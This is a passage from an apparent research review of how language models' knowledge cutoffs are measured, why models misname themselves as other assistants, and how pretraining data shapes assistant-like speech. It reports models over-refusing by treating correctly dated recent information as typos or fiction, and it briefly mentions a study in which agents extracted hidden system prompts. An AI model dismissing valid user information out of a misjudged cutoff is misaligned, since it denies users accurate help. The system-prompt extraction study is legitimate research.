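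For example, suppose eight questions in date order have scores of 2, 2, 1, 2, 0, 1, 0 and 0. As a single segment, they have a mean of 1 and a cost of 6. A changepoint after the fourth score gives two segments with means of 1.75 and 0.25 and a combined cost of 1.5. With a penalty of 2 per changepoint, the total is 3.5, which is lower than the 6 for no changepoints. The best division with two changepoints lowers the combined cost only to 1.25, and its total is 5.25. PELT would return one changepoint. It would return more if the penalty were less than 0.25, so the number of changepoints depends partly on this setting.

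Some of the results, for models from 2024 and 2025, were:

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected changepoints | Self-reported cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024 and January 2025 | Late 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023 and December 2024 | April 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | September 2021 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
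| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 2024 | June 2024 | September 2021 or 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | March and June 2024 | July 2024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | February and September 2023 | December 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | February 2023 and January 2025 | April 2025 |

Grok-4 is the simplest case. It scored about 1.7 on events from the start of 2021 until late 2024, and then its score fell in two steps six weeks apart. The date of the drop agrees with the cutoff xAI declared, but when asked, the model gave a cutoff about a year too early.

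The score of gpt-oss-120b dropped from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023, ten months before the declared cutoff in the table. Its score was low even on earlier events, which suggests that its corpus may still cover those ten months. A model that recalls only heavily covered events would do badly on recent ones even if its corpus contained some text about them. Google's Gemma 3 models provide some support for this explanation. The 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions have the same declared cutoff, August 2024, but the smaller model's score dropped in January 2024, while the larger model's last drop came in May.

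### Refusals that look like ignorance

An answer of "I don't know" doesn't match the correct answer, so it lowers a model's score just as a wrong answer would. This makes the test hard to interpret for models trained to decline questions about recent events. Suppose Northmoor's corpus for Tansy 3 ended in January, but fine-tuning taught the model to decline questions about anything after the previous June. The benchmark would put the cutoff in June, although the model might be able to answer many questions about the autumn.

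Gemini 2.5 Flash could be a real case of this. Its last changepoint came seven months before Google's declared cutoff, and it declined to answer 99% of the questions about later events. The scores can't show whether it lacked the answers or had learned not to give them.

Pęzik and colleagues therefore report the rate of refusals beside the scores. For Claude Sonnet 4 the two measures need to be read together:

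| Events | Average score | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 to February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| After December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |

The researchers suggest that Anthropic may have first trained the model on data ending in early 2023 and later added selected material that ran to late 2024. This is a conjecture, and the refusals offer another reading. If every refusal scored 0, the average score on the questions that Claude did answer was about 1.75 in both of the first two periods. The fall in February 2023 would then consist entirely of extra refusals. Claude may have declined those questions because it knew less about the later events, or because it had become more cautious about them. (The same calculation for gpt-oss-120b still shows a large fall, from about 0.77 to 0.28.)

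The date of the first changepoint is another reason to doubt the two-phase explanation. At least eleven models from nine companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI, had the first of their two changepoints in the last ten days of February 2023. It would be odd if so many companies had ended a training phase in the same ten days. A change in the questions could produce this pattern, for example if the events after February 2023 were more obscure on average. Shared sources of training data might also contribute. Grok-4 and GPT-4o had no changepoint that month, so the cause did not affect every model equally.

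Asking a model to guess would reduce the problem of refusals. In the main version of *FinCutBench*, the model has to choose one of four possible answers to every question. A model that knows nothing should then be right about 25% of the time.

### Different dates for different subjects

*FinCutBench* contains 9,000 questions about finance, with 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about Chinese markets and half are in English about American ones. Each month's questions divide equally among economic data and policy, industries and their supply chains, market-wide movements, and movements of individual assets such as shares.

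Li and colleagues fit a line to each model's monthly accuracy. The line starts flat, slopes down, then flattens at a lower level. They define the cutoff as the first month at that lower level, and repeat the procedure on 1,000 random resamples of the questions to see how much the cutoff moves.

| Model | Declared cutoff | First month at the lower level | Range in the middle 90% of resamples |
|---|---|---|---|
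| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |

The result for Haiku 4.5 supports Anthropic's practice of giving two dates. The model's accuracy reached the lower level in February 2025, the month Anthropic gives for reliable knowledge and five months before the training data ends in July. Even the late end of the estimated range, April, is before July. But the estimate is rough. Accuracy fell from 37.0% in January to 27.2% in February, and both figures are based on 200 questions and are not far above chance.

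Two of the OpenAI results show the opposite pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have some knowledge of events after its declared February cutoff, since it did not reach the lower level until June. Later text could have entered during post-training, such as through fine-tuning examples that staff wrote in the spring. Some of the facts may also have been available before the month the researchers assigned them to, a limitation they acknowledge.

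The date varied by subject within a single model. Haiku 5.5's accuracy reached its lower level in March 2026 for the movements of whole markets, in June for industries, and in August for economic data and policy. Its accuracy on individual assets showed no clear decline. These dates are provisional because the October 2026 questions did not yet exist when the researchers tested the model. For every model with a reliable date for at least one subject, knowledge of economic data and policy lasted the longest, although for Sol it tied with knowledge of individual assets.

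Coverage is again a plausible reason, because far more people write about a central bank's interest-rate decision than about one fund's return in March. Li and colleagues did not count documents, so this is a guess. Some questions might also be easier to answer from general knowledge of the economy.

To check whether the dates applied to other tasks, they asked four models for companies' quarterly earnings per share. Sol was right, within a small margin, for 87% of the results published before its decline began and 31% of those published after the decline ended. An older model, given the same questions as a control, had a much smaller drop. GPT-5.6 Luna also had a clear drop relative to the control, but Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8 did not. A cutoff measured on one set of financial questions may therefore be a poor guide to what a model knows on another set, and a worse guide to what it knows about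 phones or programming libraries.

### Why a model gives too early a date

In the *LLMLagBench* results, about 20 of the 34 models with a detected changepoint gave a cutoff earlier than their last changepoint, and nine gave a later one. Four of those nine were Llama models that gave the exact date Meta declares, as one would expect if Meta had put that date in their training examples or system prompt.

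If Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5 gave cutoff dates that were too early, the library versions they recommended were even further behind their real cutoffs than the study in the previous section found.

There are three main explanations for early dates, and nobody has tested any of them directly on the cutoffs that models report.

Text about recent months is still sparse when a corpus ends, so a model that inferred its cutoff from how much it knew about each month might choose too early a date. Some indirect evidence comes from a test in which van Adrichem and colleagues asked base versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose corpus ended in December 2023, to continue sentences about the current year. The average answer was between 2011 and 2016, depending on the model's size and stage of pretraining. In the corpus, the year that most often followed the word "In" was 2008 or 2010. A bias toward the years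 with the most text would explain why the answers were so early, but the answers did not match the most common year, and in one case they varied by 15 years between prompts.

Models may also copy the date from other assistants. Early ChatGPT conversations posted online often gave September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended, as the limit of the assistant's knowledge. A newer model trained on those conversations could repeat the date, much as early assistants often repeated the name ChatGPT. Gemini 2.0 Flash sometimes gave September 2021, although Google declares June 2024 and the test supported that date. Amazon's Nova Lite gave October 2021. A shortage of recent text is hard to accept as the only explanation for these dates, since there should be plenty of documents about 2022. For gpt-oss-120b, the source could equally be OpenAI's own older training examples.

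The third possibility is that developers deliberately make their models cautious. A developer might prefer an assistant that gives too early a date to one that claims knowledge it lacks. Pęzik and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for the date gpt-oss-120b gave. But that model declined only 32% of the questions about events after September 2023, which makes general caution a weaker explanation.

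The closest experiment concerns the current year instead of the cutoff. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on several versions of the same examples. With the original examples, the model gave the current year as 2023. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, which left 76% of the data, it consistently gave 2021. When they instead added a constant to all the four-digit numbers, the year it gave shifted by almost exactly that constant.

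Fine-tuning examples can therefore determine the date a model states, even when they are few compared with the pretraining corpus. This makes the copying explanation more plausible, because a batch of old assistant dialogues would contain old dates. It doesn't show that copying happened in any commercial model. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of a base model on data that differs only in whether it includes assistants giving September 2021 as their cutoff, and then ask both copies for theirs.

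### The year a model assumes

A model with no date in its prompt still has to assume a year to work out someone's age or decide which product is the latest. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that, after fine-tuning, the models they studied assumed a year within one year of the end of their post-training data, whether the researchers asked for the year directly or inferred it from the tense of the next verb.

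That assumption becomes less accurate the longer people use the model. If Tansy 3 assumed it was still the year its corpus ended, it would be right at its release in September and a year behind by the following January. Two years later, it would calculate that a person born in 1990 was three years younger than they were. A date in the system prompt can correct the stated year, although the model may keep using verb tenses that fit the old one.

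Fine-tuning also makes the model more confident in its answer. The base versions of OLMo 2 gave their most likely year a probability of about 4% to 6%. The fine-tuned versions gave 2023 a probability of 52% to 60%, and their answers no longer varied between prompts, even though they had no more information about the real date.

A confident but outdated assumption can lead an assistant to reject correct information. If a user shows Tansy 3 an article dated two years after its corpus ended, the model may treat the date as a typo or the article as fiction. Van Adrichem and colleagues cite two reports from 2025, by the programmer Simon Willison and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, as examples of models that refused too much because they misjudged their cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues describe a related error, in which a model asked when the boxer George Foreman died might reply that he is still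 alive as of 2025. He died on 21 March 2025.

In other cases, the model gives outdated information without mentioning that it might be out of date. For example, Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B indirectly whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed any intervention. The European Union had made that level its limit in February 2024, after the model's declared cutoff of December 2023. The model relied on older American thresholds, which offer less protection.

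## Which names do assistants give themselves, and how has that changed?

An assistant's wrong name for itself is easier to trace than a wrong cutoff date, which it could have picked up almost anywhere. Nobody could have written the name before the product existed. In the survey of 190 models described earlier, one of Anthropic's Claude models answered a question in Russian by saying it was DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek released that model in December 2024, so Claude had almost certainly learned from some text written after the release. Older names narrow the date much less. A model that calls itself ChatGPT could have learned the name from text written at any time since November 2022.

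### Assistants trained on text from before ChatGPT

A model whose pretraining data ended before late 2022, and which was never taught a name, couldn't have called itself ChatGPT. A reader commenting on *Some models don't identify with their official name* claims that some such models say they are Siri or Alexa, Apple's and Amazon's voice assistants, but names no model and gives no evidence. There doesn't seem to be a published test of the claim. The claim is plausible because people had been writing about Siri and Alexa for years and few other AI assistants were as well known.

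Names from that period can still come up. In the 190-model survey, a model from OpenAI was asked in French what to call it and replied "Google Assistant", the name of a product from 2016. But its training data probably also mentioned ChatGPT many times, so this answer is weak evidence of what a model would do if its training data had never mentioned ChatGPT.

The best-documented case from an early corpus is GPT-4, whose training data ended in September 2021. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites reports of GPT-4 calling itself GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so the corpus would have contained plenty of text about it. The name GPT-3.5 came into use around the launch of ChatGPT, more than a year after the data ended. GPT-4 probably learned that name from later text, perhaps during post-training, although it could have produced the name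 by extending the series.

The claim about Siri and Alexa would be fairly easy to test. Somebody could fine-tune a Pythia model on dialogues that never name the assistant, then ask it who it is. The Pythia models, which Šekrst studied, were trained on a corpus assembled before many conversations with AI assistants were available.

### ChatGPT as the usual wrong answer

Most of the well-known cases from 2023 and 2024 involve ChatGPT. ByteDance's Seed identified itself as GPT. Spark, made by the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to OpenAI's website for developers. iFlytek denied that Spark was a repackaged ChatGPT and said the two companies had used similar public datasets.

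DeepSeek V3 became the most famous example of an assistant giving another model's name within days of its release. EMEA Tribune's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT*, a republished TechCrunch article, describes tests in which the model said it was a version of GPT-4 from 2023. When asked how to connect a program to DeepSeek, it explained how to connect to OpenAI instead. GPT-4 was 21 months old by then, and OpenAI had since released GPT-4o and o1. This older name fits the pattern for software libraries, where models tend to suggest a version that people have had years to write about.

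In the March 2026 survey of 102 models, DeepSeek V3 gave another assistant's name in 16% of its answers. The hosting service may have been running a later update of the model, so the rate in December 2024 may have been different.

When asked in Chinese, some assistants reportedly linked themselves to the Chinese company Baidu instead of giving the more usual answer, ChatGPT. Li and colleagues list a report that Google's Gemini Pro, when asked in Chinese, claimed to be Baidu's assistant Wenxin, known in English as ERNIE Bot. They also describe a conversation in which a user asked Bard, Google's earlier assistant, in Chinese whether Baidu had developed it. Bard said yes, denied that Google had developed it, and gave the same answers when the user switched to English. This case is weaker evidence than Gemini Pro's because the user's first question suggested the answer.

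These reports can't show how common the problem was, because people post the surprising answers and not the correct ones. Li and colleagues published the first systematic count in November 2024. They collected questions about identity from the internet and used a language model to write variations, for a total of 77. Where possible, they asked in a foreign language, using Chinese for models from English-speaking countries and English for Chinese models. A second language model classified the answers, and the researchers stopped testing each model at its first error. Seven of the 27 models (26%) made an error.

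The researchers divided the errors into six types:

| Type | What the model gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | Its name or version | GPT-4 says it is GPT-3 |
| Reference | Links and documentation | Spark gives a link to OpenAI's developer site |
| Capabilities | What it can do | A general model says it can make medical diagnoses |
| Profile | Its purpose, version or background | A model describes itself vaguely and leaves out its maker |
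| Relationship | Its connection with a company | Bard says it is a Baidu product |
| Creation | Who made it | Gemini Pro says Baidu created it |

In the experiment, 63% of errors were about the assistant's maker, while wrong names and wrong links were rare. Li and colleagues suggest that developers had already fixed the most publicized kinds of error. Spark, for instance, by then answered every question about its identity with the same prepared statement. If so, a survey of names alone would have missed most of the errors.

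The count is rough. Three of the 27 models were versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and never trained as an assistant. The paper also reports seven affected models in one place and six in another.

### More names in 2025 and 2026

By early 2026, models were identifying themselves as a wider range of assistants. *Just Ask* (2026) used automated agents to question 41 commercial models, mainly to test whether the agents could extract hidden system prompts. Eleven of the models named another company as their developer. Five named OpenAI, four DeepSeek and four Anthropic, with some naming more than one. A model from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, named both OpenAI and Anthropic, so the confusion wasn't limited to Chinese developers.

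The March 2026 survey sent each of its 102 models 32 different prompts through OpenRouter, in English and Chinese, and repeated some to collect 56 answers per model. The prompts included greetings, direct questions such as "What is your name?", and a question that gave the model's official name and asked whether it was correct. The number of models that claimed to be something else is 36 in the post's introduction and 38 in its results. The second figure fits better, because 64 of the 102 models always gave their official names.

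DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale had the highest rate, at 77%, and its reasoning included a plan to answer "As ChatGPT". Kimi K2.5 came next at 39% and usually gave the name Claude. Alibaba's Qwen3 Coder Flash said it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These rates include names that appeared only in a model's reasoning, which users may not see. A program searched for the names, so it might also have counted some sentences in which a model rejected a name.

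ChatGPT and Claude were also the two most common wrong names in the larger survey of 190 models. But Nvidia's Nemotron models mostly claimed to be Qwen or ChatGPT, a Qwen model claimed in Chinese to be Gemini, and a DeepSeek model did the same in Japanese. *STEMMA* (2026), which used several AI agents to try to talk models out of their identities, found that the false claims mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Because the agents pressured the models, these answers are better evidence of which names a model will accept than of which it would give an ordinary user.

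The most recent figures come from ZenMux's *Data Explorer*. ZenMux, which sells access to models from many developers, collected 50,700 answers from 48 models in ten languages. The models identified themselves correctly in 84.5% of the answers and named another company or its assistant in 8.2%. In the rest, they refused or gave no name, such as by saying only that they were an AI.

OpenAI was still the most common wrong answer, with about 1,540 of the 4,150 false claims, followed by Anthropic with roughly 1,200. But one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made about half of the false OpenAI claims. If ZenMux had left it out, Anthropic would have been first by a wide margin. Such rankings depend heavily on which models a survey includes, so they are weak evidence that one name has overtaken another. There is better evidence that the names became more varied, since the 2026 surveys all found several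 different ones.

ZenMux doesn't explain how it worded its questions or whether it checked for hidden system prompts. Its figures are useful mainly because they include models too new for the other surveys.

The amount of text about each assistant may only partly explain these names. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models could recognise text they had written. The models' reasoning suggested that they regarded GPT, Claude and occasionally Gemini as the best models, and they often attributed well-written text to one of them. A model that has learned to associate good answers with Claude might then infer from its own good answers that it is Claude. The study was about who wrote a text, so applying its findings to how models answer "Who are you?" is a guess.

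### What the surveys count

The surveys seem to disagree about how common wrong names are, but much of the difference comes from how many times they asked:

| Survey | Answers per model | Models that gave another assistant's name or maker at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | Up to 77 | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| March 2026 survey | 56 | 38 of 102 (37%) |
| 190-model survey, 2026 | 320 | About 60% |
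| ZenMux, 2026 | 1,000 to 1,100 | 26 of 48 (54%) |

In the 190-model survey, each model answered eight questions in eight languages, five times each, for a total of 320 answers. If a model gave a wrong name in 0.3% of its answers, and each answer were independent of the others, it would have a 15% chance of giving at least one wrong name in the March survey's 56 answers and a 62% chance in the larger survey's 320.

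The figure of 60% also overstates the problem for a typical model. The median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers, or three at most. The rate across all models' answers was much higher, about 8%, because a small number of models gave wrong names most of the time.

To be confident that the names came from the models, the researcher had to exclude services that added hidden system prompts. Of the 238 models available through OpenRouter, 180 had at least one provider that passed the token-count check for such prompts, and the researcher ran another ten directly. OpenRouter can normally send a request to any of several companies that host the same model, and some of these might not have passed the check, so the researcher fixed one provider for each model and turned off automatic switching.

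Even this didn't remove every difference between providers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names at about the same rate through Anthropic's own service and Amazon's, but significantly more often through Google's. The survey doesn't explain why. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no clear difference between providers.

The survey also measured how consistent each model's wrong answers were, as the share that gave its most common wrong name. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a later update of it, and Kimi K2.5 all scored between about 95% and 100%, because nearly every wrong answer was Claude. The fine-tuned OLMo models named ChatGPT with similar consistency. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it used more than a dozen names, and the most common one made up less than half of its wrong answers.

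This difference suggests that Kimi learned a specific wrong name, while Perceptron did not learn any name well. Distillation from Claude could explain Kimi's consistency, but a corpus in which Claude was the most prominent assistant could have a similar effect.

The three invented names (Meridian-4, Solace and Cobalt) provided a baseline for the leading questions, such as "Are you Claude?" If a model answers yes to Claude 30% of the time and to the invented names 25% of the time, only the five-point difference suggests a link with Claude in particular.

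After Qwen, models most often accepted the names Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They almost never accepted Llama, which is hard to explain by the number of documents alone, because people have written a great deal about the series since Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023. Much of that text is about running or modifying Llama, though, and comparatively little may consist of an assistant introducing itself as Llama. Nobody has counted the two kinds of text separately and compared the counts with the names models accept.

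### The language of the question

Across the 190 models combined, mismatches were least common in English and most common in Japanese. In ZenMux's figures, models identified themselves least often in Korean (80.7%) and most often in simplified Chinese (90.7%), with English at 87.6%. Chinese probably came first because 28 of the 48 models in that data were from Chinese companies.

Individual models varied much more than these averages. For five of the models ZenMux tested, the table shows how often each identified itself correctly. Traditional Chinese is the script used in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

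| Model | Simplified Chinese | Traditional Chinese | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent Hy3 preview | 98.2% | 64.5% | 59.1% | 0.9% |
| ByteDance Doubao Seed 2.0 Code | 97.3% | 70.9% | 57.3% | 10.0% |
| Z.ai GLM-5.1 | 94.5% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.3% | 99.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83.6% |

The three Chinese models did best in simplified Chinese. Their developers may have written most of the fine-tuning examples about identity in that language, and what the models learned from them did not fully carry over to other languages. In French, the models would then have had to rely more on names from elsewhere in their training. Across all ten languages, Tencent's model named Anthropic in 29% of its answers and GLM-5.1 named Google in 25%.

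Claude Opus 4.8 had the opposite problem, failing to identify itself in 36 of 110 answers in simplified Chinese but in only one of 110 in traditional Chinese. It named DeepSeek about 29 times across all languages, so it probably did so in most of the simplified Chinese failures. This supports the idea that a model infers its name partly from the language of the conversation. DeepSeek is a company in mainland China, where simplified Chinese is standard, so an assistant's answers in that script are more likely to have come from DeepSeek than answers in the traditional script used in Taiwan. A general weakness in Chinese would presumably have affected both scripts.

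Claude Sonnet 4.6 may have made the same kind of inference in French. It failed to identify itself in 18 French answers, and it named Mistral, a French company, about 18 times across all languages. ZenMux doesn't break down the wrong names by language, so the match could be a coincidence.

Results for the same model also differ between surveys. In the March survey, Sonnet 4.6 said it was ChatGPT in answer to one Chinese question and DeepSeek in answer to another, but it never misidentified itself in Chinese in ZenMux's test. The wording of the questions may explain this, or Anthropic may have changed something between the two tests.

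Local competitors don't explain every effect of language on the names models give. A Gemini model in the 190-model survey identified itself in Japanese as GPT-4o, and a Mistral model answered in Japanese that people called it Bing. Neither name belongs to a Japanese company. If developers wrote few Japanese training examples about identity, models would learn their own names less reliably in that language and would be more likely to give the names of the world's best-known assistants.

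### The right family but the wrong version

None of these surveys measured how often models get their version wrong. The 190-model survey counted only names from outside a model's own family, and ZenMux groups wrong answers by company. The evidence on versions therefore consists mostly of single answers.

When assistants name their own version, they tend to name one that is well over a year old. When the software company Opper asked six models to introduce themselves with their full version, Gemini 3 Flash identified itself as Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google had announced in February 2024. Gemini gave this wrong version without qualification, although Opper's summary describes all six models as cautious about their versions.

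Claude Haiku 4.5 has called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in June 2024. Haiku 4.5's training data ran to July 2025, and by then Anthropic had also released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the first Claude 4 models. Text about a model version accumulates over time, as it does for a software library, so the data would have contained much more about Claude 3.5 Sonnet than about its successors.

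The name could also have come from fine-tuning examples written for earlier models, if Anthropic reused them and some contained the old version. Qwen3 Coder Flash also called itself Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that the name was common in text outside Anthropic. One answer from each model isn't enough to choose between these explanations.

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) tested this kind of knowledge more systematically with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions about what models know of themselves and their circumstances. One part covers facts about the model, including which language model it is. Among the 16 models tested, those trained as assistants did better than their base versions on the dataset but not on general knowledge. Claude 3 Opus scored highest but was still far below the human baseline on some tasks.

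The comparison with base models suggests that post-training adds knowledge about the model that pretraining doesn't provide. But the comparison covers the whole dataset, which also includes tasks such as recognising one's own writing, so it doesn't show how much post-training improves answers about a model's version. In a newer test, researchers could ask several generations of one model family for their exact version, without a system prompt, and record the release date of each version named. If the wrong answers were usually the versions with the most text about them in the corpus, the accumulation of text would be a good explanation for the errors.

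### Why release dates are a poor guide

The shift in these cases from ChatGPT to Claude, Qwen and DeepSeek could come from newer corpora or from post-training, which developers were also changing over the same years. Some of the answers did require newer text, since no model trained only on text from 2022 could have called itself DeepSeek-V3. But the cases are ordered by the models' release dates, which can come more than a year after their corpora end.

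Post-training may have made ChatGPT a less common answer even if it was just as common in the corpus. After DeepSeek V3 and other models drew attention by claiming to be ChatGPT, competing developers had a reason to train that answer away. *does distilling claude carry the persona with it*, a 2026 study of seven models, cites researcher Ryan Greenblatt's analysis of the reasoning of Kimi K3, a newer model from Moonshot. OpenAI appeared in that reasoning as a maker to avoid naming three times as often as Anthropic did. If developers warn models mainly against naming OpenAI, Claude would become a more common wrong answer without any change in the corpus.

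The answers can change within days. In the same study, Kimi K3 said it was Claude in four of ten runs with an empty system prompt on 17 July 2026. Three days later, the researchers sent the same question to the same service, and the model said it was Kimi in all ten runs. If the true rate of "Claude" answers had still been 40%, the chance of ten correct answers in a row would have been about 0.6%. Moonshot can't have pretrained a new model in three days, so the researchers suspect that it changed how it served the model.

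Successive versions from the same developer also move in both directions. The table shows how often they identified themselves correctly in ZenMux's test:

| Developer | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 95.5% | Claude Opus 5.5: 100% |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1: 64.2% | GLM-5.3 Prime: 98.5% |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.5-Pro: 97.3% | MiMo-V2.6-Pro: 90.3% |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 100% | Grok 4.7: 94.3% |
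| DeepSeek | V4 Flash: 96.6% | V4.1 Flash: 8.4% |

DeepSeek's result is the hardest to explain by the date of the corpus. V4 Flash named OpenAI in only 2% of its answers, but V4.1 Flash did so in 77%, and the name it used most was still "ChatGPT", almost two years after V3 became known for the same mistake. The web can't have changed enough between the V4 Flash and V4.1 Flash releases to produce such a difference. More likely, DeepSeek changed the post-training, perhaps by leaving out examples that taught the model its name, or V4 Flash had a hidden system prompt when ZenMux tested it.

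A model can have a low rate of correct answers because it gives no name rather than a wrong one. Ling-2.6-1T, from the Chinese developer inclusionAI, identified itself in only 19% of its answers, but it named another company in well under 1%. In nearly all the others it gave no name or refused. Its post-training may have taught it not to give a name when its confidence was low, or simply to describe itself as an AI.

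Researchers would have to hold post-training constant to measure the effect of the corpus. They could take base models whose corpora ended in different years, fine-tune each on the same dialogues with all assistant names removed, and then ask each model who it is. If the answers were Siri for corpora ending before late 2022, ChatGPT for those ending in 2023, and a mixture of names for those ending in 2025, the date of the text would be the most likely explanation.

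## Does newer pretraining data by itself make a model speak as an AI assistant?

Base models best show the effect of the corpus alone, because their developers haven't yet trained them on example dialogues. Šekrst compared base models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia's corpus, the Pile, predates the spread of assistant conversations on the web, while OLMo 2's runs to the end of 2023 and contains some of them. Šekrst predicted that OLMo 2 would learn from this newer text to talk about itself as assistants do, even before post-training, but the prediction failed.

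The result is relevant to the wrong names discussed in the previous section. If recent web text were enough to make a model speak as an assistant, a corpus full of conversations with Claude might be enough to make a model call itself Claude. If it isn't enough, the names in the corpus matter only after post-training has made the model speak as an assistant.

### Forty prompts at 66 points in training

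The developers of both families published checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Šekrst ran prompts from a fixed set of forty on 34 checkpoints of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, 32 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, and three further versions of the OLMo 2 model from successive stages of its post-training. The models produced about 90,000 continuations in total.

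Base models don't reliably answer questions, so many of the prompts were ordinary text to continue. Ten items concerned statements such as "I am conscious" and "I am afraid of being shut down". Each item appeared in five framings, and each checkpoint continued every version 25 times, for a total of 1,250 continuations. The table shows how often the fully pretrained OLMo 2 base model and the finished assistant responded with a denial.

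| Framing | Prompt for "I am conscious" | Base model | Finished assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The question "Are you conscious?" and a space for the answer | 41% | 59% |
| Fiction | A story in which somebody puts the question to a chatbot | 54% | 36% |
| Quotation | An unfinished sentence about what generated the words "I am conscious" | 10% | 2% |
| Report | An unfinished sentence about what "the model" did when asked | 31% | 30% |
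| Negated | A claim that the system has no inner life, followed by the question | 54% | 92% |

The percentages cover all ten statements. A program counted any continuation with words such as "no" or "I don't" as a denial. Those words are common, so the base model's figures are weak evidence of its view of itself. The finished assistant's figures are more informative. It denied the statements far more often when the prompt first stated that it had no inner life, although the question was the same as in the direct framing.

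In the simplest test of the prediction, Šekrst took the unfinished sentence "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words, including "feelings", "opinions" and "access". At the end of pretraining, Pythia assigned "feelings" 0.5% of the six words' combined probability and "access" 94%. OLMo 2 assigned "feelings" 0.1% and "access" 96%, despite its newer corpus. Its figure for "feelings" stayed at about 2% or less from the first billion tokens to the last.

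"Access" did so well because "I don't have access" is a common phrase in ordinary English. In Dolma, the corpus Šekrst used to represent OLMo 2's pretraining data, it is 34 times as common as "I don't have feelings". Both base models completed the sentence with something people often say they lack, even though it began with "As an AI language model". After SFT, OLMo 2 gave "opinions" 30%, "feelings" 25% and "access" 24%.

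### How often assistants' phrases appear in each corpus

Šekrst counted phrases in both pretraining corpora and in two sets of post-training data for OLMo 2. One set contains the SFT examples. The other contains pairs of answers for preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better answer of each pair. The numbers are occurrences per billion tokens:

| Phrase | The Pile | Dolma | SFT examples | Preference pairs |
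|---|---|---|---|---|
| As an AI language model | 0 | 0.28 | 2,664 | 4,907 |
| I am an AI | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| I am a language model | 0 | 0.03 | 41 | 146 |
| I don't have feelings | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| I don't have access | 72 | 100 | 729 | 1,489 |
| I don't have time | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The counts for the preference pairs include the rejected answers, so they show that a phrase is present but not that the training favours it.

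The phrase "As an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens, but it occurs 742 times in Dolma's 2.6 trillion. At that rate, OLMo 2 would have trained on it about 1,100 times during pretraining. The SFT examples contain it 1,737 times, which isn't many more, but they total only about 0.65 billion tokens. The phrase therefore appears once every 375,000 tokens in the SFT examples, compared with once every 3.5 billion in Dolma.

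The total number of times a phrase appears can help explain how well a model recalls facts, but it is hard to explain OLMo 2's change this way, since the totals before and during SFT were similar. Šekrst attributes the change to how people selected the SFT examples, which put the phrase in the assistant's own turn. It may also have helped that SFT comes after pretraining and that developers sometimes train on the SFT examples more than once.

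### Writing a chatbot's lines and answering as one

The newer corpus did have some effect. The OLMo 2 base model produced 765 first-person statements about being an AI in 40,000 continuations (1.9%), while Pythia produced 62 in 42,500 (0.15%). Šekrst read all 62 of Pythia's statements and judged them accidental. When asked whether it was conscious, Pythia tended to continue as a person, such as someone discussing meditation or answering a reporter.

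However, OLMo 2 made 74% of its statements in the fiction framing, where it was writing lines for a chatbot whose reply the prompt had already begun. It made them in about 7% of the story continuations, compared with 0.8% of its answers when the prompt asked the question directly.

OLMo 2 produced no first-person AI statements after a billion tokens of pretraining, but it produced some by the next checkpoint, at 147 billion. The number then fluctuated without growing over the remaining 3.85 trillion tokens. If the model had merely needed more exposure to text about chatbots, or more general ability, the number should have kept rising.

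Šekrst summarizes the difference with a ratio:

$$\rho=\frac{\text{continuations with a first-person AI statement}}{\text{continuations that refer to an AI in the third person}}$$

The ratio divides the number of first-person statements such as "I am an AI" by the number of third-person ones such as "the chatbot replied". It was 0.008 for Pythia and 0.065 for the OLMo 2 base model, each averaged over all its checkpoints, and 1.95 for the finished OLMo 2 assistant. Out of 1,250 continuations, the fully pretrained base model wrote about an AI in the third person roughly 390 times and spoke as one about 22 times. The finished assistant wrote about an AI in the third person about 220 times and spoke as one about 420 times.

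Part of that change depended on the chat template. Šekrst gave the base model plain text but gave the post-trained versions their template, then repeated the test on those versions without it:

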